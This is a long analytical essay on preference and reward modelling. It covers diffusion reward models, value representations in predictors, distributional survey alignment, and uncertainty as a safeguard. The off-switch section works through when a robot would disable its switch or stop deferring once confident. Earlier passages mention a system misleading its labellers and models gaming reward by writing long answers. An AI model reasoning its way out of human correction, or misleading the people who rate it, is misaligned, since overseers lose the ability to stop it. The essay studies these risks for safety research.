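2. The program takes the rating r₀, chooses one of 1,000 noise levels at random, and mixes in Gaussian noise ε, so that the noisy rating is √ᾱ r₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) ε. The number ᾱ is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is a lot.
3. The head receives the noisy rating, the noise level and h, and predicts ε. The loss is the squared error of this prediction over the attributes that have ratings.

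To score a new answer, the program starts with pure noise and uses the head to remove it in ten steps. It does this 32 times in parallel and usually averages the resulting ratings.

The head is trained with squared error, which normally teaches a model the mean. Here the head predicts the noise, and the best prediction depends on the noisy rating's value. Suppose 60% of ratings are 1 and 40% are 5. With only a little noise, a value of 4.9 almost certainly came from a 5 and a value of 1.2 from a 1, so the head learns to move each towards the nearer peak. With heavy noise, a value could have come from either peak, so the head moves it towards the middle. As the noise decreases over the ten steps, each sample ends up near one peak or the other, and a perfectly trained head would send 60% of them to 1.

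But the default settings change these proportions. During training, the program sometimes replaces h with a generic vector, so the head also learns to remove noise without information about which answer it is scoring. When sampling, the program multiplies the difference between the specific and generic predictions by 7, a technique called guidance. A multiplier of 1 would sample from the distribution the head has learned. If the ratings of all answers form a bell curve, and one answer has a curve of the same shape centred 0.2 higher, a multiplier of 7 would centre that answer's samples 1.4 higher.

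DRM-Multi evidently ranks answers best at settings that reproduce its learned distribution less accurately. Exaggerating differences with a larger multiplier makes answers easier to rank from a few random samples, which would explain why the model scores 65.6 on RewardBench v2 with a multiplier of 7 and only 57.6 with a multiplier of 1. But the exaggerated samples no longer show how people's ratings are distributed. Using more steps to remove the noise should follow the learned process more exactly, yet going from 10 steps to 100 lowers the score from 65.6 to 49.4.

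DRM-Multi requires modest extra computation. It takes 64 milliseconds to score an answer, compared with 39 for FsfairX and 48 for QRM. Drawing 32 samples takes barely longer than drawing one, and drawing only one lowers its score on RewardBench v2 to 56.5.

A second version, DRM-Pref, learned from 273,000 comparisons. Comparisons contain no ratings to add noise to, so the developers assigned a target of 0.5 to each preferred answer and −0.5 to each rejected one. They also added a Bradley–Terry term to the loss. If an answer wins 60% of its comparisons, 60% of its targets are 0.5 and the rest are −0.5. The model could then learn two peaks even if every annotator felt the same way about the answer and merely chose inconsistently. The distance between the peaks would come from the gap of 1 that the developers chose, so it couldn't measure how far apart people's opinions are.

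### Split ratings and split predictions

Repeated human ratings give some direct evidence of how often people disagree. For the HelpSteer2 dataset, several people rated the same answers from 0 to 4. According to *Diffusion Reward Models*, the ratings for helpfulness formed separated clusters on 28.2% of the answers, and 24.3% of the answers received both low and high ratings. For correctness, the figures were 27.8% and 24.2%. In MultiPref, a dataset of repeated comparisons, annotators preferred different answers in 45.6% of pairs. Disagreement also depends on the criterion. When annotators judged harmlessness, they agreed completely on 87.1% of the MultiPref examples.

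A small sample of ratings can form clusters by chance even when the population's ratings don't. Suppose people's ratings of an answer have a single peak, with 40% giving a 2, 20% each giving a 1 or a 3, and 10% each giving a 0 or a 4. If three people rate it, there is a 40% chance that their ratings leave a gap, such as 1, 1 and 3. A good part of the 28.2% could be due to chance, depending on how many people rated each answer and what counts as a cluster.

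The same uncertainty affects tests of whether the model produces separate peaks for the answers that raters disagreed about. DRM-Multi's samples for helpfulness fell into separated regions on 37.6% of the answers where human ratings differed by at most one point. This rose to 55.5% where ratings differed by two points or more, and 63.2% where there were both low and high ratings. For correctness, the three figures were 37.6%, 54.7% and 62.0%. The trend supports the claim that the model has learned something about disagreement, but separated samples are only weak evidence that people disagree about a particular answer.

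Human ratings for helpfulness differed by at least two points on 43% of the answers. If the model's test had the same mix, people would have differed that much on only 53% of the answers for which the model predicted several peaks. A program that asked the user a question whenever the model predicted several peaks would therefore often ask about answers on which the raters nearly agreed. Some of these predictions may still be correct, because a few raters can agree by chance even when the wider population is divided.

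*Diffusion Reward Models* also measures the distance between the predicted and human distributions of ratings (lower is better). One baseline is a simple prior that predicts the same overall distribution for every answer.

| Distance to human ratings | Helpfulness: DRM-Multi | Helpfulness: prior | Correctness: DRM-Multi | Correctness: prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.804 | 1.030 | 0.846 | 1.019 |
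| Jensen–Shannon | 0.215 | 0.231 | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| L1 | 0.907 | 1.012 | 1.006 | 0.994 |

For helpfulness, DRM-Multi is better than the prior on all three measures. For correctness, it is better only on the Wasserstein distance, and the prior is better on the other two measures even though it does not use the answer. The Wasserstein distance is how far probability has to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other, so if everyone gives a 4, predicting 3 scores better than predicting 0. The other two measures compare the probabilities at each rating separately, so those two predictions score the same. DRM-Multi seems to put probability in roughly the right part of the scale for correctness, but not in the exact proportions.

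The other baselines were a single predicted value and a Gaussian that was also the same for every answer. None was a Gaussian, categorical or quantile head trained to predict a separate distribution for each answer. The distances therefore show that predicting a separate distribution for each answer can be useful, but not that this requires a diffusion head.

### Benchmark averages

*Diffusion Reward Models* reports average scores over six tests, which check whether a model picks the better of two or more answers.

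| Model | Output | Reported average |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Scalar | 62.3 |
| QRM | Quantiles | 64.1 |
| FsfairX | Scalar | 64.3 |
| URM | Gaussian | 66.1 |
| DRM-Multi | Diffusion samples | 66.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | Scalar | 76.9 |

DRM-Multi's lead of 2.1 points over QRM combines the effects of a different head, a different underlying network and different training data. The paper attributes DRM-Multi's lead over both QRM and ArmoRM to the head, because it describes all three models as having the same training data and underlying network, which is incorrect for QRM. DRM-Multi's underlying network is FsfairX, while Dorka's model card for the version of QRM in the comparison lists a Skywork reward model. The card also lists 80,000 Skywork comparisons as training data for the network that weights the attributes.

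ArmoRM is a better match for DRM-Multi, but much of DRM-Multi's lead over it comes from one column, the RMB benchmark (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). RMB has easier tests, in which a model chooses between two answers, and harder ones, in which it has to rank the best answer above several others. DRM-Multi's 78.0 covers only the pairs, while the 64.6 that *RMB* reports for ArmoRM is an overall score that includes the harder tests. On pairs alone, ArmoRM averages 72.5.

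DRM-Multi's own scores on the four parts of RMB average about 70.6. Using that figure in place of 78.0 lowers its overall average to 65.0, which puts it behind URM and only 0.7 points ahead of FsfairX, the scalar model whose network it uses. (The labels in RMB come from GPT-4, which agreed with human annotators on about three pairs in four, so even this column is an indirect test of human preferences.)

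ArmoRM's scores also differ between sources. Skywork reports 59.7 on JudgeBench and 69.3 on RM-Bench, while *Diffusion Reward Models* reports 53.2 and 67.7. With Skywork's figures for all six tests, ArmoRM averages 63.6, which reduces the reported lead from 3.9 points to about 1.4. The smaller lead could still be a real benefit of the new head.

One claim in the text also conflicts with the paper's main table. According to the text, DRM-Multi's score of 58.6 on JudgeBench, a test of factual and logical correctness, is higher than the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The main table lists 59.8 for GPT-4o and 64.8 for Claude. The claim is true only of the scores in a separate table, 54.3 and 54.6, which the two models got when judging with a particular prompt.

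To check how much the random sampling matters, the developers ran DRM-Multi with ten different random seeds. It averaged 65.9, slightly below the headline figure, with a standard deviation of 0.18. These runs don't show how much the result would vary if they trained the head again. The developers also chose DRM-Multi's settings by their scores on RewardBench v2, one of the six tests, although the model still scores below ArmoRM there, 65.6 against 66.5.

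Training data seems to matter more than the choice of head. A version of the diffusion model trained on 240,000 examples with five rated attributes scored 54.6 on RewardBench v2, while one trained on 284,000 examples with 19 attributes scored 63.9. Skywork's scalar model, which uses a different underlying network and much more training data, beats DRM-Multi by more than ten points on average. DRM-Multi's developers acknowledge that it doesn't match the best scalar models and that they trained it on far less data than industrial reward models use.

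Other recent models are consistent with this. A 27-billion-parameter model from 2025 that learns distributions of labels averages 67.0, less than a point above the reported figure for DRM-Multi. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) represents the possible rewards for an answer with an energy curve, and also uses RewardBench and RMB. Both benchmarks label one answer as better, so a high score on them can't confirm that the curve has the right shape.

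Engineers can also judge a reward model by how well a language model trained with it performs. With DRM-Multi as the reward, a language model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, against 73.6 with FsfairX and 71.5 with ArmoRM. On the harder Arena-Hard v2, the scores were 2.0, 1.3 and 1.0. If training used the average of the samples, as the paper suggests for ordinary RLHF, these gains don't show whether the spread is useful.

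### Decisions that use the spread

*Diffusion Reward Models* tests two ways to use the spread in decisions. One is to abstain when the samples for two answers overlap heavily. For a pair, let p be the share of sample comparisons in which one answer scores higher than the other. The uncertainty is 1 − |2p − 1|, which is 0 when one answer always scores higher and 1 when each scores higher half the time. With several candidates, the program instead estimates the chance that the runner-up is better than the answer with the highest mean.

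When the model abstained on the 30% of RMB helpfulness pairs it was most uncertain about, its accuracy on the rest was 88.1%, compared with 80.8% on all pairs. It was therefore right on only about 64% of the pairs it set aside, so its less certain decisions were also less reliable. Abstaining raised accuracy by 4.6 to 7.0 points on the other parts of RMB. On five sets of problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, the average gain was 2.8 points, with gains ranging from 1.0 point on one coding test to 6.2 points on mathematics.

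These gains are useful, but a scalar model can abstain too. Its Bradley–Terry probability is near 50% when two scores are close, and a program could set those pairs aside. The paper doesn't compare the two methods, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on having a distribution for each answer.

The other way is to rank answers by a lower confidence bound, here the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, when the program has to choose one. This improved accuracy in all nine settings tested, but only by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. The gains on the problems with checkable answers were at most 0.18 points, not much more than the standard deviation of 0.10 across random seeds on the same benchmark.

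Cautious scoring had a far larger effect in the experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, where it cut the categorical model's preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%. Their rule was much more cautious, and they tested it on prompts that put the two labelling instructions in conflict. On an ordinary benchmark, a wide spread of scores may only mean that an answer is hard to judge, which is a much weaker reason to prefer another answer.

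## Preference models inside a general-purpose predictor

Every head compared so far sits on a language model first trained to predict text. Nobody chose how that model stores information about what people want, so a designer who can choose the head may be unable to choose the form of that information. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, developed this argument in *Alignment By Default* and in a long exchange with John Maxwell in 2020, which began as a discussion of OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

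### Why prediction may leave nothing simple to read

Wentworth's argument has four premises.

1. Training rewards a general predictor for predicting its data and for nothing else.
2. With unlimited computing power, the best predictor would simulate the physical process behind the data, particle by particle, and revise the simulation by Bayes' rule.
3. The simulation would contain people's values only as a scattered pattern, with no single variable that rises when someone gets what they want.
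4. Labels don't show where the values are, because the best way to predict labels is to model how people come to produce them.

Anyone who reads out "the preferences" may therefore get a proxy that usually goes along with what people want but isn't the same thing. In Wentworth's example, if the people who label photographs regularly mistake a certain soft toy for a koala, a perfect predictor of their labels will repeat the mistake. A similar mistake about values could be dangerous, because if a powerful system tries to bring about the label "satisfied", misleading the labellers might be easier than satisfying anyone.

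Real networks have to summarise instead. Wentworth calls a summary a natural abstraction if it keeps the information about a thing that matters far away from it and drops the rest. "Tree" is an example, because the exact position of each molecule in a trunk makes no difference on the other side of the forest, but the presence of the tree might. Many networks trained only for prediction have a neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees. Wentworth bases his 70% estimate for human values on this observation.

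*Alignment By Default* then considers training such a network further on labels about what people want. The easiest way for the network to score well is to use the representation of values it already has. The labels must be good enough to pick out that representation, but too noisy for the network to learn the labellers' quirks. The essay says that no labels may meet both conditions. It estimates a 10–20% chance that this step works, even if the simple representation exists, and about a 10% chance that the whole path works in the short term.

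Wentworth later clarified that he is fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He is much less confident about values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. If so, a network might represent the values of many groups separately and contain no single utility function.

A reviewer of the essay objected that this approach still depends on knowing what form preferences take. Inverse reinforcement learning goes wrong if it looks for a utility function and people don't have one, but a search inside a network also has to look for the right type of object. Wentworth replied that his scenario requires only that whatever people have, whether or not it is a utility function, is simple to express in concepts the network has already learned. This is a reasonable answer for a system that learns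 to use the representation by itself, but a designer who wants to extract the representation and show it to someone still needs to know what type of object to look for.

The predictor may also have no matching concept to extract. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on the difficulties of specifying human values, gives the example of depression. People talk about depression as one thing, but many psychologists believe it is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. A predictor could model all the symptoms in detail without having a variable for depression. A designer could still add a head that returns a depression score from 0 to 10, but the score would come from how the designer combined the symptoms. This problem is separate from the one Armstrong and Mindermann raised, that behaviour doesn't determine what a person wants. Someone who knew exactly what people wanted would still have to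 translate it into the predictor's terms.

The essay proposes testing such a score by whether people have good reason to think it tracks the truth. They might trust it more than their own judgement, as they would trust an excellent psychiatrist. Agreement with people's own estimates would be the wrong target, because a system could achieve it by fooling them.

### Maxwell's replies

Maxwell thought that locating human values was harder than locating koalas, but the same kind of problem. He pointed to transfer learning, in which engineers reuse a network trained on one task for another. A network that has learned to tell other animals apart can learn to recognise koalas because it already has components that help describe them. A language model starts from a better position with values, since it was trained on what people write about them.

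He also argued that the outcome depends on how people engineer the system, and that designers needn't let it discard an abstract concept once it can model the underlying physics. People seem to have several notions of a sandwich, he said, because they can define the word and then recognise a sandwich that doesn't fit the definition. Wentworth answered that this shows only that the definition was poor. He accepted that engineers could train for something besides prediction, but said they would then need another criterion for a good representation, and that nobody has a reliable one.

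Maxwell's most concrete proposal was to train diverse models that all fit the data. The system could ask people about cases on which the models disagree and act where they agree. Wentworth thought this missed the problem because, in his view, the data fully determine the target, and it is the wrong one.

Suppose annotators compare 1,000 pairs of answers. In 940 pairs, they pick the answer that readers want. In the other 60, both answers run over a page, and the annotators pick the longer one although readers want the shorter. A model of readers' wishes predicts 940 of the choices, while a model of the annotators can predict all 1,000. If engineers keep only the networks that fit best, every network they keep will model the annotators, whatever its architecture. These networks will agree on the 60 bad choices, so a system that acts only when they agree will still favor the longer answer in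 such cases.

Now suppose the engineers never collected any pairs with answers over a page long. Both models fit the remaining 940 choices perfectly. A diverse set of networks might include both kinds, which would disagree about long answers, and the program could then ask about them. So Maxwell's method helps with gaps in the data. Real preference data also contain errors, and Wentworth's objection applies to those. *Alignment By Default* describes a third, hopeful case, in which the network is trained on the 60 bad choices but can't learn the rule behind them, so it ends up with a model of readers that is right 94% of the time. More data or a larger network could make the rule learnable and remove this accidental protection.

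Maxwell also replied that a proxy can be good enough, since even the moral judgements of a perfect simulation of a kind person are only a proxy for human values. Wentworth agreed that they are a proxy but said he wouldn't trust such a person with nuclear weapons without a second key and other safeguards. He compared Maxwell's suggestions to a wooden truss bridge, a good design that is certain to fail beyond some length that nobody has worked out. He also conceded that he hadn't carefully separated the claim that a method might work on a weak system from the claim that it would keep working as systems became more powerful.

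Most of this dispute is about the content of the preference model rather than its form. A prediction of annotators' choices is still about annotators whether it is a number, a distribution or a sentence, so the premises about what training rewards and what labels refer to don't limit the output type. The premise that values would exist only as a scattered pattern is about the form of the internal representation. A designer could attach a head with five outputs to the particle simulation as easily as to a small network, but requiring five probabilities as output doesn't make the network store preferences in that form.

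Wentworth's argument is convincing about a predictor with unlimited computing power, but he doesn't say when, or at what size, real networks would start to behave that way, and he acknowledged that nobody knows. Maxwell's replies are about systems that engineers can build and test. For these systems, experiments must determine whether a network contains usable information about preferences.

### Describing opinions and imitating people

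Opinion surveys are convenient for such experiments because they record how people actually answered. In 2023, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* introduced OpinionQA, a dataset built from US polls, and compared the views that language models expressed with those of 60 demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that GPT-5 matched national opinion best on average, though each model's score varied considerably between countries.

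A model's predicted distribution of survey answers depends on how researchers ask for it. They can have the model describe the distribution, for example by estimating what percentage of people would choose each answer, or they can have it play one respondent many times and count the answers. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared the two methods on 59 economics questions from a Pew Research Center survey. Each question had four possible answers, and the models had to match the answers of the US public as a whole and of six groups within it, such as Republicans and Protestants.

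Each pair of models tested consisted of a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and its post-trained version, which developers had trained further to act as an assistant. The error is total variation distance, the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for their distribution of answers to match the model's. If 60% of people say yes and a model always says yes, the error is 0.40.

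| Model | Describing: base | Describing: post-trained | Imitating: base | Imitating: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

Post-training made the descriptions somewhat better in two of the three pairs and the imitations much worse in all three. Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable post-trained model, had an error of 0.142 when describing. A uniform guess of 25% for each answer had an error of 0.271, and the base models' imitations were hardly better on this measure. They did much better on Wasserstein distance, which counts near misses as smaller errors.

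Both kinds of model were also inaccurate about how much groups differ. When Grief-Albert and colleagues had models imitate members of the six groups, the base models produced differences about 70% as large as the real ones, while the post-trained models produced differences about twice as large as the real ones. A program that uses imitated respondents to find out whether people disagree could therefore underestimate disagreement with the base version of a network and overestimate it with the post-trained version.

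These figures have some weaknesses. The imitated respondents answered in their own words, and another language model sorted the answers into the four options. Its sorting agreed only moderately well with a human expert's. Pew collected the survey answers in 2019 and published the results, so a model may describe them well partly because they were in its training data. Opinions may also have changed since then.

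A designer who has decided on a distribution over the answers still has to choose how to obtain it. Both the probabilities a network gives to the answer options and the percentages it writes when asked about the public are distributions of this kind. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), the written percentages are closer to the distribution of human opinion, while the network's own probabilities reflect what it would answer itself and tend to concentrate on one or two options.

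Written probabilities can also be good summaries of the beliefs implied by a model's other responses. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used many responses from each model to infer an underlying belief about whether an event would occur. For the best models, a single directly requested probability had over 90% of the predictive performance of that inferred belief. Weaker models' answers were much poorer summaries. The paper inferred these beliefs from outputs, not from activity inside the network, so the result doesn't rule out further information that never reaches any output.

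A model could also predict survey answers without knowing much about people, because similarly worded questions tend to get similar answers. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tested this by comparing three language models with two simple methods that use only sentence similarity. Each method was given roughly 20%, 50% or 80% of the human responses and predicted the rest. The language models generally did better, so they seem to use something beyond similar wording.

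Related evidence exists for ratings and other labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 13 language models label texts that people had already coded, and the models disagreed with each other much more on the texts that divided the human coders. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) examined the probabilities each model assigned to the labels. For two of the models, human annotators on one dataset agreed more when the model concentrated its probability on one label. The relationship was weaker and less regular for a third model, Qwen3-32B.

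### How post-training narrows the distribution

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues argued in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that standard alignment methods might make models worse at matching the spread of opinion in a population. Later experiments mostly support this for the answers models produce, but not for their ability to describe that spread.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, first gave GPT-4o a task that requires no knowledge of opinions. They told it which distribution to follow and asked it for one answer at a time, 200 times. When told to answer 1 half the time and 5 half the time, it answered 1 every time.

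Raising the temperature, which usually makes outputs more varied, doesn't work here. Temperature is a setting that divides the scores of the possible answers before the model turns them into probabilities. On some targets, the scores of the top two answers differed by 14. Turning that gap into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of 14 / ln(70/30), or about 16.5, but the maximum is 2. At that setting, the top answer would still have a probability of 99.9%.

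To find where the narrowing comes from, Jang and colleagues repeated the task with OLMo-2, whose developers have released a version from each stage of training. The average distance from the requested distribution was 0.236 for the base model. It rose to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. To check whether more training of any kind would have this effect, they also tested Qwen2.5. A version trained further on computer code scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.540.

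Preference training is not the only cause. Developers say the assistant version of Mistral-7B had no RLHF, yet its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.20 for the base model. The base models were also unreliable. All three that the researchers tested failed on the two targets with five unequal options.

When GPT-4o could write down the requested distribution in a single response, its error was 0.03. This is weak evidence that it had already learned the distribution, because the instructions contained it. A test on 100 OpinionQA questions is more informative. GPT-4o received 100 descriptions of people, each with six traits such as age, education and party, and answered as each person. The combined answers had an error of 0.46 relative to the real distribution. Asking GPT-4o once to describe the public's answers, without personas, cut the error to 0.22. Varying the wording and the order of the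 options between personas reduced the persona error by 21%, to about 0.36, still much higher than the 0.22 from asking for a description.

GPT-4o gave the same answer 50 times out of 50 for 57% of the combinations of persona and question that were tested repeatedly. One real person might be that consistent, but a persona's six traits fit many different people, who wouldn't all agree, so the model is removing disagreement as well as noise.

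Surveys cover only a small part of human behaviour. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants to measure how much probability each model gave to the choices people made. Almost every post-trained model did worse than its base model. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason, but it has grown in newer models. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

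Binz and colleagues found that the models' most probable answers matched people's choices less often after post-training. Narrower distributions can't fully explain this, because concentrating probability on the same answers wouldn't change how often they matched. Giving a model details about the participant, such as age, nationality and education, made almost no difference to its predictions. Designers can put more of the hidden context into the input, but that helps only if the model can use it.

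Post-training need not have these effects. Researchers trained a model called Centaur on a subset of the same experiments, and it predicted people better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks outside its training data. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) found that ordinary post-training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model improved its match with answers to the World Values Survey, but reduced its match with answers to OpinionQA and another survey unless the researchers recalibrated the probabilities afterwards. The effect on how well a model matches people's opinions therefore depends on what developers train for and on which people they compare the model with.

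Developers can also train a model directly to match people's answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that models trained on survey answers about politics or COVID also matched people better on questions about misinformation and trust in institutions. Another model, trained on short answers from the quiz show *Family Feud*, became much worse at writing stories and jokes. A company that wants one network to serve as both an assistant and a model of public opinion may have to accept worse performance in one role or keep two versions.

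### Reading preferences from inside the network

If post-training changes a network's outputs more than its internal representations, designers may do better to read those representations directly. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang probed language models for the opinions of 22 demographic groups. The probes' predictions matched the distribution of human answers 52–66% better than the models' own outputs did. This was competitive with fine-tuning the whole model and took nearly 300 times less computation.

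Jahanparast and colleagues trace the gap to the final unembedding, the step that converts the internal representation into a score for each possible token. This favours Maxwell's view of present models, because the internal representation contained the information and ordinary supervised training could find it. It also suggests that designers can recover information by replacing the unembedding. But the probes learned from survey answers, so they recover how people answer surveys. The results therefore can't be used to test Wentworth's claim that the labels themselves may point to the wrong thing.

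Researchers also choose the form of a probe's output. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes probes that predict the ideology of US lawmakers on a standard scale from the activity of attention heads, components that pass information between words. The same probes also predicted the slant of news outlets, and adjusting those heads changed the political stance of the text the model wrote. As with the one-number readout of wellbeing, the probes' success shows that the information is accessible in the network, but not that the network represents politics as a single line.

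Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applies a stricter test by checking whether a network represents groups of people as further apart when their opinions differ more. The study used Mistral-7B and 169 groups defined by two traits, such as Asian Hindus. For each pair of groups, Robbani calculated the distance between their real survey answers and the distance between the network's representations of them, then correlated the two sets of distances. With 1,024 attention heads to choose from, the best would reach a correlation of up to about 0.34–0.46 by chance alone. After Robbani corrected for this, the best correlations were still as high as 0.63 for some pairs of traits, but much lower for race combined with religion.

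A probe on a single head came 21–31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers, but it recovered almost nothing about which groups favoured which answers on a particular question. For example, suppose 40% of one group and 60% of another support a policy, and the model answers 90% for both. A probe that predicts 50% for both cuts the average error from 40 points to 10 without showing which group is more favourable. A designer could not use such a probe to learn whether a particular user would prefer a short answer or a long one.

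The network also made little use of the information that Robbani found. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt with another changed the predicted opinions by less than 2% of their error. This is one preprint about one small model, and Jahanparast and colleagues did change their models' outputs by manipulating features for particular groups. Still, a representation that researchers can read may not affect what the model does, so monitoring it could mislead them about the preferences the system acts on.

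Probes trained without labels show the problem of pointing more clearly. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) studies methods that search a network for a direction separating true statements from false ones. The researchers gave a language model film reviews and asked whether each was positive. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to the prompts, the methods accurately predicted her opinion but not whether the review was positive. In a second experiment, the prompts only implied her opinion. Almost half of the probes still learned it on one part of the data, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights. Maxwell's method of comparing several models would have revealed a disagreement in the second experiment, but not among probes that all followed Alice in the first.

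## Whether a full distribution makes strong optimisation safer

If designers can't be sure that a system has learned the right preferences, they can at least have it keep its uncertainty by assigning probabilities to many utility functions. They hope the system will then hedge between these functions, ask before it acts and let people correct it. This matters most under strong optimisation, when a system searches so many options that it is likely to find ones whose scores are badly wrong.

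### The off-switch argument

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard argument for this hope. A robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0. Suppose the robot knows only that the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20, while the person knows which value is correct.

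- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. Suppose instead that its designers gave it only the mean, so that it treats the action as worth exactly 4. It would then expect a rational person always to allow the action, so waiting would also be worth 4 and the robot would gain nothing by it. If the robot's model of the person includes a 5% chance of pressing the switch by mistake, waiting is worth only 3.8, and the robot has a reason to disable the switch.

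Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove both results in general. If the person is rational and the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, waiting is strictly better. If the robot is certain of the action's value, waiting is optimal only if the person never makes a mistake. The mean utility isn't enough to calculate the value of waiting, just as it isn't enough to calculate the value of asking a user "short or long?"

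The argument depends on strong assumptions about the person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states one of them, that the person knows the action's utility and the robot doesn't. The person must also act on that knowledge. If the person decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth 2, half as much as acting. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is better than acting when e is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

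Making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful. In one set of simulations, the average value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian calculation, and extra uncertainty reduced this value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When deference ends

The incentive to wait shrinks as the robot learns. Suppose it studies the person until the chance that the action is good rises from 80% to 99%. Acting is then worth 9.7, and waiting for the person to decide is worth 9.9 if the person never errs. If the person errs more than about 2% of the time, the robot does better by acting at once. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

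If the 99% is correct, little is lost when the robot stops deferring. The danger arises if the robot's model leaves out the person's real reason for wanting to stop it. The person's protests would then look like mistakes, and more data of the same kind could make the robot more confident. Uncertainty therefore protects people only until the robot becomes confident, and whether it becomes confident of the right thing depends on how it learns preferences. The off switch was meant to guard against errors in that learning.

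Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their game, in which the person's decision is the only source of information about the objective. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### Goodhart's law and Armstrong's claim

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Liu and colleagues describe language models trained with RLHF that learn to write repetitive or overly long answers because the reward model scores such answers highly.

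Part of the problem is statistical. Suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent random error with the same distribution. An answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of only 1.5, because half of the variation in scores is error. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers therefore favours large positive errors as well as high quality. A Bayesian system given both distributions halves every score, so its estimate for the chosen answer is right on average.

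When errors are larger for some answers than for others, the correction also changes which answer ranks first. *AISC team report*, from the 2023 AI Safety Camp, simulates errors whose typical size varies at random. Expected quality rises with the score at first and then falls back towards the average, because an extreme score most likely comes from an extreme error. The best choice is therefore an answer with a moderate score.

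Stuart Armstrong claims that properly represented uncertainty can defeat this kind of failure in general. He imagines a robot that crosses a room as fast as it can. If its designers add a penalty for running over babies, it avoids babies but still crushes vases. Armstrong suggests that the robot should treat the baby as one example of what people care about. It might then estimate from other examples that people value about one object in six, each a tenth as much as a baby, and take a longer route around most objects. The robot can also correct for human overconfidence. If people first say that one object in twelve matters, then one in nine, then one in six, it can infer that they are still underestimating and go straight to an estimate of one in three.

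### Demski's objections

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, disputes the claim. His initial intuition is that if optimising one roughly correct objective is dangerous, optimising a weighted mixture of them should be too, because the mixture is another roughly correct objective. For a system that maximises expected value, the mixture is exactly that, because it reduces to a single mean utility function. The mixture may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski regards that as a difference of degree.

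His next objection is that the Bayesian correction works only if the probabilities are right. Suppose a system finds that options it values above 0.99 are worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner, one that corrects its own systematic errors, would lower its estimates of such options. Bayesian updating guarantees this only if the truth is among the hypotheses the system started with, a condition called realizability. Otherwise the system's beliefs may never settle. Calibration is also limited because it comes from experience, and strong optimisation leads to options unlike any the system has seen.

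Armstrong replies that designers can construct the set of objectives so that it must contain the true one. They would specify a process that turns observations of people into a utility function, using stated assumptions about how behaviour reveals values, and define the correct utility function as whatever the process produces. This guarantees realizability, provided that the set is enormous, but the risk is now that the assumptions are wrong. If designers assume that Alice studies at the last minute because she loves stress, the process will produce the wrong function for her, and the system will treat it as correct by definition. Demski prefers methods that don't need the truth to be in the set, partly because he doubts that people have an exact utility function.

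Even if the truth is in the set, it can lose. Suppose every candidate utility function runs from 0 to 1 and the true one has a weight of 40%. An outcome worth 0 to the true function and 1 to all the others has an expected value of 0.6. An outcome worth 1 to the true function and 0.3 to the others has an expected value of 0.58, so the system sacrifices the true function completely. With a weight w above one half this can't happen if some available outcome is worth 1 to the true function. That outcome has an expected value of at least w, so the chosen outcome, worth u to the true function, must satisfy

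w × u + (1 − w) × 1 ≥ w, and therefore u ≥ (2w − 1) / w

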